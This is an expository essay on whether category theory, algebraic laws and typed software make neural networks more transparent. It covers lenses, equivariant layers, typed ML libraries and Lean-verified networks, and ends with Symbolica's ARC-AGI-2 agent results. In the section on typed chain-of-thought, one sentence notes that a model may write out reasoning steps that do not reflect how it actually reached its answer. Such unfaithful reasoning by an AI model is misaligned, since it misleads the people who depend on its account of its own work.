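Describing training with lenses leaves the trained weights as opaque as before. Nguyen and Wu wrote training as a fold over the examples, and Cruttwell and colleagues describe it as a path through the space of parameters that depends on the dataset. In the toy network, any weights whose product is 2.5 give the right answer for x = 2. Which pair training settles on may depend on where it starts, and the theory of lenses does not distinguish between them. Gavranović's thesis locates the gap in understanding at the intermediate scale, between the low-level operations and the behaviour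 of the whole network, but lenses organize the low-level operations, which people already understood.

### A universal architecture that only memorizes

If differentiation works for functions that take and return other functions, it seems possible to learn a function directly, without weights. The Cybercat Institute's *Autodiff through function types* (2026), a post by Jules Hedges on joint work with Gavranović, pursues this idea to its conclusion.

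In the post, Hedges first works out what a gradient for a function is. Suppose a program calls a function on the input 2, and the correction passed back from the loss is −5. The function's gradient is then the pair (2, −5), which means that the output should be corrected by −5 at 2 and left alone at every other input. If the program calls the function several times, the gradient is a list of such pairs. When the program copies the function, the lists from the copies are joined, and the corrections are added up at the point where the program created the function. Programmers already knew of this method, but Hedges derives it from the structure of lenses with essentially no arbitrary choices.

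Now let the parameter be the function itself, and let the architecture do nothing except apply it:

apply : (A → B) × A → B

Any function from A to B is a possible parameter, so this would suit every supervised learning problem, and nobody would need to design an architecture again. Hedges credits the argument to Mario Alvarez-Picallo, who offered it as a reason to expect a hidden problem.

However, when the optimizer uses the gradient, it changes the function only at the training inputs. Suppose a function that returns 0 everywhere is trained on two examples, 2 ↦ 5 and 3 ↦ 7. Each step corrects its value at 2 or at 3, so after enough steps it returns almost exactly 5 and 7 there but still returns 0 at 2.5. With photographs, slightly changing one pixel of a training image would be enough to get the untrained answer. As Hedges says, such an architecture can only overfit.

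In the two-weight network, by contrast, the single training step at x = 2 also changed the output at x = 3, from 4.5 to about 5.62, because the network uses the same weights for every input. A correction learned from one example carries over to others only if the architecture connects them, which the universal architecture does not do.

The fix is to represent the unknown function with an ordinary network. When a list of corrections arrives, an inner round of training adjusts the network's weights to fit them. But then someone has to choose the inner network's architecture, and the Cybercat Institute post calls the result "ordinary deep learning with extra steps". Hedges still thinks function types could be useful, for example by letting programmers write architectures with `map` and `filter` while the software works out the gradients. Making this fast would probably require new low-level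 code.

The failed architecture is easy to inspect because its learned function is a table of training inputs and answers, and a reader can trace each entry to the examples that produced it. An ordinary network generalizes because each weight contributes to many answers, but this also means a reader can't tell what a weight is for by looking at it alone. Differentiation works equally well in both cases, so it gives no basis for choosing which inputs should share weights.

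## Can algebraic laws dictate an architecture, and what do they guarantee?

In geometric deep learning, a symmetry determines which weights a network shares. The designer picks a group, a set of reversible transformations that includes every combination of its members, such as all the shifts of an image. The designer then requires each layer to be equivariant, meaning that transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way, and solves the resulting equation for the weights.

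### A layer for two pixels

Gavranović and colleagues work through the smallest case, an image of two pixels. A linear layer with four weights turns the pixels x₁ and x₂ into

(ax₁ + bx₂, cx₁ + dx₂)

The group has two members: leave the pixels alone, or swap them. Swapping the input and then applying the layer gives (ax₂ + bx₁, cx₂ + dx₁). Applying the layer and then swapping the output gives (cx₁ + dx₂, ax₁ + bx₂). These agree for every pair of pixels only if c = b and d = a, so the permitted layers are exactly the tables

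W = [[a, b], [b, a]]

The layer now has two weights, a and b, instead of four. It multiplies the sum of the pixels by a + b and, separately, their difference by a − b. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, the pixels (5, 3) become (13, 11), so the sum triples from 8 to 24 and the difference stays at 2.

Sharing weights also affects how much a network learns from one example. Suppose the only training example is (1, 0) ↦ (2, 1). The layer with shared weights outputs (a, b), so training sets a = 2 and b = 1, and the layer then sends (0, 1), which it was not trained on, to (1, 2). A layer with four free weights learns a = 2 and c = 1, but b and d keep their random starting values because the second pixel was 0. In the universal architecture that only memorized, training on one input did not determine the output for any other.

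The same calculation works for the larger 28-by-28 photograph. If we treat opposite edges as joined, equivariance under shifts reduces a table of 614,656 weights to 784 and turns the layer into a convolution. The usual 3-by-3 patch, with its nine weights, also requires the assumption that only nearby pixels matter, which does not follow from the symmetry. Other symmetries lead to other familiar designs. Gavranović and colleagues point out that attention without positional information is equivariant under reordering of its inputs.

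### What the law settles

Equivariance survives composition. If f and h are both equivariant and g is a transformation, then

h(f(g·x)) = h(g·f(x)) = g·h(f(x))

The relu step also obeys the law, because it applies the same function to every pixel. A network of any depth built from such parts therefore obeys it too, whereas the connections in Fong and Spivak's cable example do not carry over so simply from the parts to the whole. Apart from rounding errors, the law holds for every input, however unlike the training data, and for every setting of the weights, including the random ones before training. Someone who works out what a convolutional layer detects in the middle of an image therefore knows what it detects elsewhere, except near the borders.

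But the law doesn't determine what the layer detects. With a = b = 0.5, the two-pixel layer replaces both pixels with their average, which is a blur. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, it keeps only the difference, which makes it a crude edge detector. With a = b = 0, it always returns zero and is still equivariant. Like a type, the law excludes many wrong functions but leaves many others.

It can also exclude the right one. A function is invariant if transforming the input doesn't change the output. For the two-pixel layer, this requires a = b and c = d, so both outputs depend only on the sum of the two pixels, and no later layer can recover which pixel was brighter. Likewise, a network invariant under half-turns can't reliably tell a 6 from a 9.

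### From symmetries to lists and trees

Groups contain only reversible transformations, whereas many steps in a program, such as adding up a list, lose information. Gavranović and colleagues therefore restate equivariance in a form that does not need a group. The restatement uses three definitions:

- A monad is a functor M from a category to itself, with a map η : X → M(X) that wraps a value and a map μ : M(M(X)) → M(X) that flattens two layers of wrapping into one. Wrapping and then flattening must change nothing, and the order in which several layers are flattened must not matter.
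- An algebra for M is an object A with an arrow α : M(A) → A that evaluates wrapped values, consistently with η and μ.
- An algebra homomorphism from (A, α) to (B, β) is an arrow f : A → B for which f ∘ α = β ∘ M(f). In other words, evaluating and then applying f gives the same result as applying f inside the wrapping and then evaluating.

For a group G, let M(X) = G × X. Its elements are pairs (g, x), which we can read as the unexecuted instruction "apply g to x". The map η pairs x with the transformation that does nothing, and μ merges two instructions into one. An algebra executes the instruction, so α(g, x) = g·x, and the homomorphism condition becomes f(g·x) = g·f(x), which is equivariance. For example, suppose the instruction is (swap, (5, 3)) and the layer has a = 2 and b = 1. Executing the swap first gives (3, 5), which the layer maps to (11, 13). Applying the layer inside the instruction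 first gives (swap, (13, 11)), and executing the swap then also gives (11, 13).

Lists and trees need only a functor F, without η and μ. An algebra is then any arrow F(A) → A. For lists of items of type E, the functor is F(X) = 1 + E × X, which means "either nothing, or an item together with an X". Lists are an algebra for it, because a list is either empty or a first item joined to the rest. Any starting value r₀ and step function r₁ form another algebra. A homomorphism from the first to the second must satisfy

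f([]) = r₀  and  f(x : xs) = r₁(x, f(xs))

where x : xs is the list with first item x and remainder xs. Exactly one function satisfies both equations, and it is a fold. If r₁ is a small network, f is a recurrent network. These equations do for lists what f(g·x) = g·f(x) does for symmetries, since they fix how the output responds when someone adds an item.

Other functors give other architectures:

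| Functor | Data | Map that obeys the law | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| G × X | anything G can transform | equivariant map | convolutional layer, if G is the group of shifts |
| 1 + E × X | lists | fold | encoding recurrent network |
| E + X × X | binary trees | fold over a tree | tree network |
| I → O × X | machines that take an input and return an output and a new machine | unfold | general recurrent network |

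In the last row the arrows point the other way, from A to F(A), and mathematicians call the result a coalgebra.

Weight tying follows once the step function has parameters. In Para, composing two arrows pairs their parameters, so using the same step twice gives parameters of type P × P, or two independent sets of weights. The law for a monad algebra equates carrying out two operations separately, which takes P × P, with carrying out their combination once, which takes P. The two sides can't be equal, so Gavranović and colleagues use lax algebras, which require only a specified map between them, here from P to P × P. They prove that this map must satisfy the laws of copying. For ordinary sets, the only such map is p ↦ (p, p), which gives both uses the same weights. In their appendix, they conjecture a more general result, an exact correspondence between single steps and the full networks those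 steps generate.

The paper argues for a research programme and reports no trained models. Gavranović and colleagues hope it will lead to "not merely explainable, but verifiable AI", including networks that can learn only well-typed functions. As in the `sum . map length` example, checking types would verify only part of what a network does. In 2025, a reader of the mathematician John Baez's *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024), a post on the n-Category Café blog, asked which concrete machine-learning problems categories were solving. Baez replied that category theory is better at solving abstract problems.

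### Matching a network to an algorithm

One application that did involve training concerns graph networks, which pass messages along the connections between points. Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, compared them with dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by combining the answers to smaller ones. A standard example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeatedly updates each point's distance d from the start:

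d_u ← min(d_u, min over neighbours v of (d_v + w_vu))

Here w_vu is the length of the connection from v to u. Suppose u has no known distance yet, and its neighbours are at distances 2 and 4, with connections of length 5 and 1. The new distance is min(2 + 5, 4 + 1) = 5. If we replace + with × and min with +, the same wiring computes 2 · 5 + 4 · 1 = 14, as a simple linear graph layer would.

Dudzik and Veličković describe both computations with one diagram of finite sets, whose arrows copy data from points to connections, combine the data into messages and deliver them. The diagram exposed an irregularity in a common design that updates connections as well as points. Each message goes to two places, so the delivery arrow is not a function. The code still runs, but repairing the diagram suggested a different network, with separate messages for every triple of points. That network also suits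 algorithms that find the best route between two points by trying each possible intermediate point.

Adding triples raised the average score on six classical algorithms from 35.24% to 39.43%, measured on problems outside the training distribution. Insertion sort improved most, from 15.39% to 24.67%. In a larger run with 27 algorithms, the average rose from 35.03% to 39.08% for those that work on connections and from 35.37% to 36.33% for the others. The network's extra size doesn't seem to explain the gain, since a small version with triples (36.23%) beat a large version without them (35.24%). But triples take much more computation, because 16 points have 4,096 ordered triples and only 256 ordered pairs.

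The absolute scores matter more for transparency. The new design was meant to suit the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes, but it scored only 9.00% on that algorithm, up from 7.46%, so a reader who concluded from the wiring that the trained network runs Floyd-Warshall would be badly wrong.

### Laws as training losses

When nobody knows how to build a law into the layers, a designer can penalize violations during training. Gavranović (2020), in *Learning Functors using Gradient Descent*, developed this idea from CycleGAN, a system that turns photographs of horses into zebras and back without matched pairs of pictures. It trains a network f from horses to zebras and a network g from zebras to horses, with the requirement that g ∘ f and f ∘ g should each change nothing. For the horses, the penalty is the average over training images x of

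‖g(f(x)) − x‖₁

which adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Other networks, called discriminators, push the outputs to look like real zebras and horses.

In Gavranović's generalization, the designer draws a graph of datasets and networks and lists the equations that paths through it should satisfy. A functor assigns an actual network to each arrow. With random initial weights, these networks usually violate the equations, and training reduces the violations. If the violations reach zero, the functor satisfies the equations too, so in this sense gradient descent can learn a functor.

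Gavranović tested this on CelebA, more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, split into faces with and without glasses. One network learned to separate a picture into a face without glasses and a list of 100 numbers describing the glasses, and another learned to recombine them. The system could add, change and remove glasses, and the same 100 numbers produced a similar style of glasses on different faces. But training was unstable, faint outlines sometimes remained after removal, and Gavranović judged the pictures only by eye.

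The equations in this experiment require only that a round trip return the original picture, and nothing in them refers to glasses. Similarly, CycleGAN could satisfy its equations by turning each horse into a zebra that belongs in some other photograph, as long as g turned that zebra back into the original horse. The intended meaning has to come from the datasets, the discriminators and the inductive biases of convolutional networks.

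*Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers* (Mahadevan, 2026), a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML, presents a similar method called diagrammatic backpropagation. For every triangle of arrows in which h should equal g ∘ f, the method adds the squared difference between the two results to the loss, and it does the same for squares. Mahadevan reports that a student's course project achieved an eightfold speedup over an ordinary transformer on 4-by-4 Sudoku. This is a modest test, because only 288 completed grids of that size exist.

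Setting W = [[a, b], [b, a]] guarantees that the law holds for every input, while a penalty only encourages it to hold on the training data. This difference matters less if a large network would learn the law anyway from enough data.

### Does scale make built-in laws unnecessary?

The most prominent example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. According to *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), AlphaFold 3 relaxed the strict equivariance of earlier versions. Models without strict equivariance usually rely on data augmentation, training on randomly rotated copies of the examples. Equivariant layers for three-dimensional rotations can be complicated and slow, so dropping them frees computing power for a larger network or more training.

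*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the trade-off on simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. It compared an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant under rotations, shifts and reflections, at training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant transformer had about half the loss at every budget. It also needed less data, but data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary transformer trained for thousands of passes over a small dataset.

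The advantage in computing power may not carry over to actual training time or to much larger training runs. Brehmer and colleagues counted idealized operations, and two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Their largest training runs also used only about a millionth of the computation used to train the largest language models at the time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million samples to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. In each case the loss fell roughly as a power of the training compute C, in proportion to C^(−γ), but the exponent γ depended on the architecture:

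| Network | Geometric features it uses | Exponent γ | Loss remaining after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw relative positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | higher-order geometric features | 0.403 | 40% |

Adding a symmetry penalty to the unconstrained network did not improve its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to learn. However, the four networks differed in more than symmetry. The unconstrained one was a basic message-passing network, used because ordinary transformers had trained unstably.

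Transformers have since done better on this kind of problem. In *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) trained a generic transformer with an objective that steers its internal representations towards rotational equivariance. It performed comparably to leading equivariant models on a large collection of molecules.

*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which learns rotational symmetry entirely from augmented data. PET matched or beat published reference models on several molecular properties, with less computation per prediction. Larger versions were more accurate and followed the symmetry more closely.

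Abbott and colleagues also showed how an exact law can hinder a model. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with features of increasing angular order. Order 0 does not change under rotation, order 1 turns like an arrow, and higher orders capture finer patterns. Higher orders require a lot of computation, so designers usually stop at a low order and multiply those features together to produce the higher ones. In a gold crystal, however, each atom's surroundings are so symmetrical that the low-order features nearly vanish, and multiplying them recovers little. On this task, equivariant networks with too low a cutoff often generalized no better than predicting zero for the higher orders. Networks with a high enough cutoff generalized but required much more computation.

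Both sides still build in some laws. PET works with the displacements between atoms, so shifting a whole molecule can't affect its predictions, and it also handles the reordering of identical atoms exactly. Brehmer and colleagues' ordinary transformer respects reordering too. The two sides disagree mainly about rotations, where exactness takes a lot of computation. For rotations, recent results support learning the symmetry when data are plentiful and accuracy is the goal.

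Recursion may be harder to learn than symmetry. In an April 2024 comment on Baez's post, written while recruiting for the company Symbolica, Gavranović claimed that transformers learn the symmetries of groups but fail at structured recursion, the kind of computation that folds and unfolds describe. One plausible reason is that random rotations can cover the possible orientations of a molecule quite densely, whereas lists have no maximum length, so training can never cover them all. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, while a general fold takes one step per item. But a model that writes out intermediate results can take more steps, so a failure in a single pass would not show that it can't carry out the recursion at all. The comment is also more than two years old and, on its own, weak evidence about current models.

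### What a learned symmetry lacks

Suppose a two-pixel layer with four free weights, trained with swapped copies, ends up with the weights [[2, 1], [1.1, 2]]. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 1.1). If we swap the input's pixels, apply the layer and swap the result back, we get (2, 1). An equivariant layer would give the same answer both times. Here, each answer lies 0.05 from their average. Domina and colleagues use this spread as their equivariance error, but for rotated atoms instead of two pixels.

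Domina and colleagues tested a PET model that predicts energies, forces and stresses in materials, and found that the median ratio of equivariance error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stresses. Most of the inaccuracy therefore came from other sources. Abbott and colleagues found that imperfect symmetry had little effect on most of the physical quantities they calculated.

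But these figures describe only the tested inputs. They set no limit on the error for a new molecule, and further training could change them. In image segmentation, where a network labels the region that each object covers, *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) reports that augmentation, even with an added penalty, was not reliable enough to guarantee equivariance when individual objects change size. Equivariance also does not always improve with model size. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), larger vision and speech models generally did worse on one of two measures of equivariance.

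Algebra is still useful for inspecting a network that learns its symmetry instead of having it built in. Domina and colleagues split the signals in each layer of PET according to how they respond to rotation, much as the two-pixel image splits into a sum and a difference. For roughly the first 20 passes over the data, the predictions hardly changed when the material was rotated, whatever quantity PET was learning to predict. Then the predicted forces abruptly began to turn with the material, as forces should. The analysis also led to a simple adjustment of the final weights that reduced the equivariance error. The analysis shows which kinds of geometric information a layer carries, but not how the network uses that information.

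For a small group, an engineer can also restore the guarantee after training by running the network on every transformed copy of the input, undoing each transformation and averaging the results. This turns [[2, 1], [1.1, 2]] into [[2, 1.05], [1.05, 2]], which satisfies the law exactly. There are infinitely many rotations in space, so averaging over a sample of them generally gives only an approximation, and each extra copy requires more computation. Even when the average is exact, the guarantee covers only the final output. The layers inside need not respect the symmetry, so someone studying how the network works can't rely on it there.

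## What do types make visible in machine-learning software?

To study what happens inside a network, researchers need software that gives them access to it. Libraries built on functional ideas make access easier by keeping a model's numbers visible, and their types let programmers declare more about what those numbers are.

### Models as functions and plain data

JAX, a Python library from Google, expects a model to be a pure function of its parameters and its input. Its main tools are higher-order functions. `grad` turns a function that computes a loss into one that computes the slopes. `vmap` turns a function of one example into a function of a whole batch, and `jit` compiles a function so that it runs faster. Because they compose, one line is enough to get separate slopes for every example in a batch:

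```
jit(vmap(grad(loss), in_axes=(None, 0)))
```

Here `None` makes `vmap` use the same parameters for every example, and `0` makes it split the data into examples. In PyTorch, a more widely used library, the slopes normally accumulate inside the model until the program clears them. A programmer who forgets the line `opt.zero_grad()` trains on the sum of old and new slopes and gets no error message. JAX returns the slopes as an ordinary value, so the program doesn't need to clear them.

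Python does not enforce purity, though. Suppose a function multiplies its input by a global variable `scale`, which is 2. After `jit` compiles it, an input of 3 gives 6. If the programmer then changes `scale` to 10, an input of 3 still gives 6, because the compiled version kept the old value. In Haskell, a function that depends on a changeable variable must declare this in its type.

Since the parameters are an input, they have to live somewhere outside the function. JAX programmers keep them in a tree of ordinary lists and dictionaries with arrays at the leaves, and `jax.tree.map` applies a function to every leaf, much as `map` does to every element of a list. In Equinox, a library built on JAX, the model itself is such a tree. This line replaces one table of weights:

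```
new = eqx.tree_at(lambda m: m.layers[0].weight, model, W)
```

The result is a copy of the model with the new table W. The original is unchanged, so a researcher can run both and compare them.

Weights are stored in the model, but the values that pass between layers exist only during a run. Penzai, a library that Daniel Johnson developed at Google DeepMind, makes these accessible by storing each small step as its own node in the tree, including steps inside attention. Its companion tool Treescope displays the tree as an outline that unfolds, with arrays drawn as coloured grids. To read the values after every relu-like step, the researcher inserts a new step there:

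```
pz.select(model).at_instances_of(pz.nn.Elementwise)
  .insert_after(Record(store))
```

`Record` is a short layer, written by the researcher, that saves whatever passes through it. A similar layer can overwrite the value instead. Take a network with two hidden numbers:

h₁ = relu(2x),  h₂ = relu(3 − x),  y = h₁ + h₂

For x = 1, the hidden numbers h₁ and h₂ are 2 and 2, and the output is 4. For x = 2, they are 4 and 1, and the output is 5. If we run the network on 1 again but overwrite h₁ with the 4 recorded from the other run, the output becomes 6. Overwriting only h₂ with its recorded 1 gives 3. So the rise from 4 to 5 combines an increase of 2 through h₁ with a decrease of 1 through h₂, which we couldn't tell from the outputs alone.

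Researchers call this activation patching. PyTorch users can do it by attaching functions called hooks to a model, but Penzai makes the change part of the model's visible structure. In either library, patching measures how much a hidden number affects an output, but not what the number stands for. In deeper networks, the separate effects need not add up to the combined effect.

### How common are shape errors?

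The type programmers most often want to declare is the shape of an array. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) describes a typical PyTorch mistake, in which a layer multiplies its input by an 80-by-10 matrix but the previous layer returns the wrong number of values. Python raises no error until data reach that line, which may be after many hours of computing.

Estimates of how often this happens depend on what the researchers counted. Wu, Shen and Chen (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Tensor Shape Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, call shape faults the most prevalent result of misusing deep-learning libraries, and collected 146 crashing programs to study them. Shape faults are less prominent in broader samples. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* (2024) drew on 92,542 crashes in public notebooks (documents that mix code with its results), and its evaluators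 labelled 746 of them by hand. Shape mismatches made up 5.5%, and a related failure to combine arrays of different shapes another 1.6%. The most common crash, at 17.8%, came from using a variable that did not exist. *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (2019) found that shape mismatches accounted for a median of 0.75% of the questions about each library on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, though 5.50% for Keras. The proportion is higher in *JunoBench* (2025), at 16 of 111 crashes, but that collection deliberately balances different libraries, so it doesn't show how common these crashes are in practice.

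Declared shapes would also let programmers find these errors earlier. In the notebook sample, only 8.3% of crashes occurred while the program was building a model, compared with 19.4% during training and 18.4% during evaluation. *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?* attributes this partly to libraries that don't fully check whether the data fit until training begins.

These crash counts exclude shape errors that don't cause a crash. Libraries often stretch a smaller array to match a larger one, which is called broadcasting. Suppose a model correctly predicts 1, 2 and 3 for three examples. If the predictions are stored as a column and the answers as a plain list, subtracting one from the other compares every prediction with every answer and produces a 3-by-3 table. The mean square of that table is 12/9, or about 1.33, although the true error is zero. With the same mistake, a model that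 predicts 2 every time gets only about 0.67. Training would therefore move a perfect model towards constant predictions without raising an error.

A shape checker that permits automatic broadcasting would accept this program too. Named axes prevent the error. If both arrays have an axis called `batch`, a library such as Penzai uses that name to match each prediction to its answer. Dex, an experimental language from Google, gives each axis its own type. A programmer can declare rows and columns as different types, and the compiler rejects code that confuses them, even when they have the same size, as in a 28-by-28 photograph.

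Hasktorch, which brings PyTorch's arrays to Haskell, puts the whole shape in the type. With some details removed, the first layer of the cat network would have the type

```
Tensor '[n, 784] -> Tensor '[n, 32]
```

The letter `n` stands for any number of photographs. Because it appears twice, the layer must return one row for each photograph it receives. The compiler checks this before the program loads any photographs.

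Shape information also helps when a language model writes the code. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026), a system for fixing deep-learning programs, generally repaired more shape mismatches when it gave the model explicit shapes. Some programs still failed because fixing the first mismatch let them run as far as the next fault.

### Diagrams that translate into code

Types describe connections one at a time. To show a whole architecture, researchers draw diagrams, and several recent notations are precise enough to convert into code. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) adapts a notation that the physicist Roger Penrose devised for arrays. Each array is drawn as a circle with one leg for each axis. Joining two legs means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and any leg left free becomes an axis of the resulting array.

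These diagrams correspond one to one with calls to `einsum`, a PyTorch function that takes a short pattern of letters. With a = [1, 2] and b = [3, 4], three patterns give three different products:

| Pattern | Free legs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `i,i->` | none | 1·3 + 2·4 = 11 |
| `i,i->i` | one | [3, 8] |
| `i,j->ij` | two | [[3, 4], [6, 8]] |

As his largest example, Barbiero draws Steerling-8B, a language model whose designers placed a layer of human-readable concepts before its output. The drawing translates into 33 lines of PyTorch, with a single attention head and without the batch axis. In this form, a reader can notice things that are easy to miss in a long technical report. Near the end of the listing, after the program has added up the concepts' contribution `ce`, come these two lines:

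```
Z = Z - ce
Z = Z + ce
```

The first line removes the concepts from the internal state Z, and the second puts them back. Unless someone edits `ce` in between, the two lines cancel out and the model's output is the same as it would be without the concept layer. If the listing matches the released model, the concepts can be used to steer the model, but it does not depend on them for its ordinary output.

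The 33 lines describe the architecture but do not include the roughly eight billion trained parameters. Barbiero notes that the notation is exact only for operations built from multiplying and adding, so relu, masking and selecting the strongest concepts need special symbols. Drawings of full architectures also become unwieldy. `einsum` matches letters only within one call, so an `e` in one line and an `e` in the next can refer to unrelated axes.

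Other notations make different trade-offs. Tull and colleagues' string diagrams are more abstract and do not map directly onto PyTorch operations. In Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams, each axis is a wire, and a wire that runs past an operation marks an axis along which the same work repeats. This shows engineers which calculations they can split into blocks. Barbiero reports that Abbott and Gioele Zardini later used the diagrams to derive versions of attention that need less memory. This is the kind of practical benefit that the Cybercat Institute found missing from diagrams of architectures, although it concerns speed and memory more than understanding.

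### Networks in proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Some, like Lean, are also functional programming languages with very expressive types. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural-network library in Lean that looks much like PyTorch. An array's shape is part of its type, and layers compose only when their shapes match. Broadcasting is an explicit step, so the type checker would reject the faulty subtraction above.

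The library converts a model into a graph of basic operations. George and colleagues proved that, for any such graph G whose basic operations have correct derivatives,

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

DG(x) is the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and s is the correction at the output. Elliott derived much the same guarantee, but here a computer has checked the proof, and the guarantee covers a library that can train recognizable modern architectures.

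The same graph also has several meanings, as a string diagram does under different functors. Lean can evaluate it with exact real numbers, with the rounded numbers that computers use, or with intervals. Evaluating it with intervals gives bounds on the learned function's output. In the network with two hidden numbers, if x lies between 1 and 2, then h₁ lies between 2 and 4, h₂ lies between 1 and 2, and their sum lies between 3 and 6. So no input in that range, tested or not, can give an output above 6.

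The bound is loose, because the true output is x + 3, which stays between 4 and 5. Intervals treat h₁ and h₂ as if they varied independently. The extremes 3 and 6 are the outputs that patching produced, and no real input in the range produces them. A tighter method bounds each value by a linear formula in x, which keeps track of the shared input. Of 30 questions about handwritten-digit classifiers, George and colleagues' Lean code proved 0 with intervals and 6 with linear bounds. An outside tool reached 13, but its results count as proved only after Lean has checked them.

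For a simpler linear classifier of 8-by-8 digits, the Lean checker certified for 318 of 360 test images that changing every pixel by up to 0.02 could not change the answer. The classifier was right on 349 of the 360. These certificates show that an answer is stable, but not why the classifier gave it. Extending them to realistic arithmetic is also slow. One stage of designing a neural controller took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with an exact model of 32-bit rounding.

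A proof also covers only what someone stated. George and colleagues warn that a certificate for a network with the wrong attention mask is "still a certificate, but not for the intended computation". Their proofs also don't cover their fast graphics-card code, which users have to test or trust. Even the language for stating properties can be ambiguous. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard format for questions about networks, is therefore defined in another proof assistant, Agda, to make sure that its syntax and semantics agree.

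### When the types match and the program is wrong

A shape checker accepts two layers in either order if each maps 512 numbers to 512 numbers, even when only one order makes sense. For example, one layer might convert the readings of 512 thermometers from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and another might flag frost by outputting 1 for every reading below zero and 0 for every other. For a reading of 14 °F, the correct order gives −10 °C and then 1. If the frost layer runs first, it receives 14 and outputs 0, which the conversion layer turns into about −17.8, a meaningless result.

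A programmer can fix this by declaring `Fahrenheit`, `Celsius` and `Flag` as separate types. The compiler then rejects the wrong order, as Dex rejects swapped rows and columns. But this works only because the programmer knows what each list of numbers means. Nobody has declared a meaning for the numbers passed between trained layers, such as those in the cat network, so better types could only record an interpretation that a researcher had already made.

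### Programs that call language models

Many programs now use a language model as one component, and in these programs people choose what passes between the parts. A program that reads invoices can require the model to return a record with a field `total` of type number and a field `currency` that must be EUR or USD. If the model replies "about forty euros", the program rejects the reply and queries the model again. But if the model returns a total of 4100 for an invoice of 41.00, the program accepts it, because the type only requires a number.

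The check can also take place while the model writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software can rule out tokens that would break the required format. Type-constrained code generation extends this to the types of a programming language. Suppose the model has written this much TypeScript, where `name` is a piece of text:

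```
let n: number = name.
```

The continuation `length` is allowed because `name.length` is a number. `toUpperCase()` returns text, but the software can't forbid it, since `name.toUpperCase().length` is also a number. The software therefore checks whether any continuation could lead to the right type, and blocks a token only if none can. The finished line will compile, but it can still be wrong. If the task was to count the words in `name`, `name.length` would compile but count characters instead.

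Typed chain-of-thought applies the same idea to reasoning that a model writes out in steps. Suppose a car travels 60 km in one hour and then another 60 km in two hours, and we want its average speed. If every quantity has a type, a checker rejects a step that adds kilometres to hours. But it accepts a step that averages the two speeds, 60 and 30 km/h, to get 45 km/h. This answer has the right type but the wrong value, since 120 km divided by 3 hours is 40 km/h. A richer type system could require a proof that the formula fits the question, as Lean can, but someone would have to state the question formally first. Even a correct derivation may not be faithful, since the model may have reached its answer another way and written the steps to fit.

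### The Symbolica case

In 2024 the startup Symbolica was trying to design networks from category theory, and by 2026 it was publishing results from typed programs that run other companies' models. George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded it around 2022. Its research leads, Gavranović and Paul Lessard, described its early history in an April 2024 comment on Baez's post. The company first planned to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, graphs whose connections can join more than two points. That proved unviable, and about five months before the comment the company turned to categorical deep learning, which aims to derive architectures from algebraic laws. Gavranović and Lessard expected this approach to push models towards more robust patterns that are also "interpretable and verifiable". They also reported progress on a text model that, unlike most language models,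 did not produce its output one token at a time.

Morgan went further when the company launched publicly and announced $33 million in funding, telling VentureBeat that being able to describe an architecture also means being able to describe what it learns. Morgan called this "a one-way ticket to interpretability in AI models". The two-pixel layer is a counterexample to the general claim, because one line fully describes its architecture but doesn't determine whether it learns to blur an image or detect edges. Morgan also promised smaller models that would need less data because their structure was built in.

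Symbolica's best-known result came from elsewhere. On February 10, 2026, the company published Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), which describes an agent built with its software framework Agentica. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The agent runs a language model made by another company and gives it a persistent Python workspace, where it can test programs and hand subtasks to copies of itself. It raised the scores of all three models that Symbolica tried on the public set of 120 puzzles:

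| Model | Alone | With Agentica | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 → $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 → $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 → $10.40 |

The figure for GPT 5.2 alone covers only 107 of the puzzles. It scored 53.33% on all 120, so its gain was larger than the table shows. For Opus 4.6, the gain of 6.25 points is between seven and eight puzzles.

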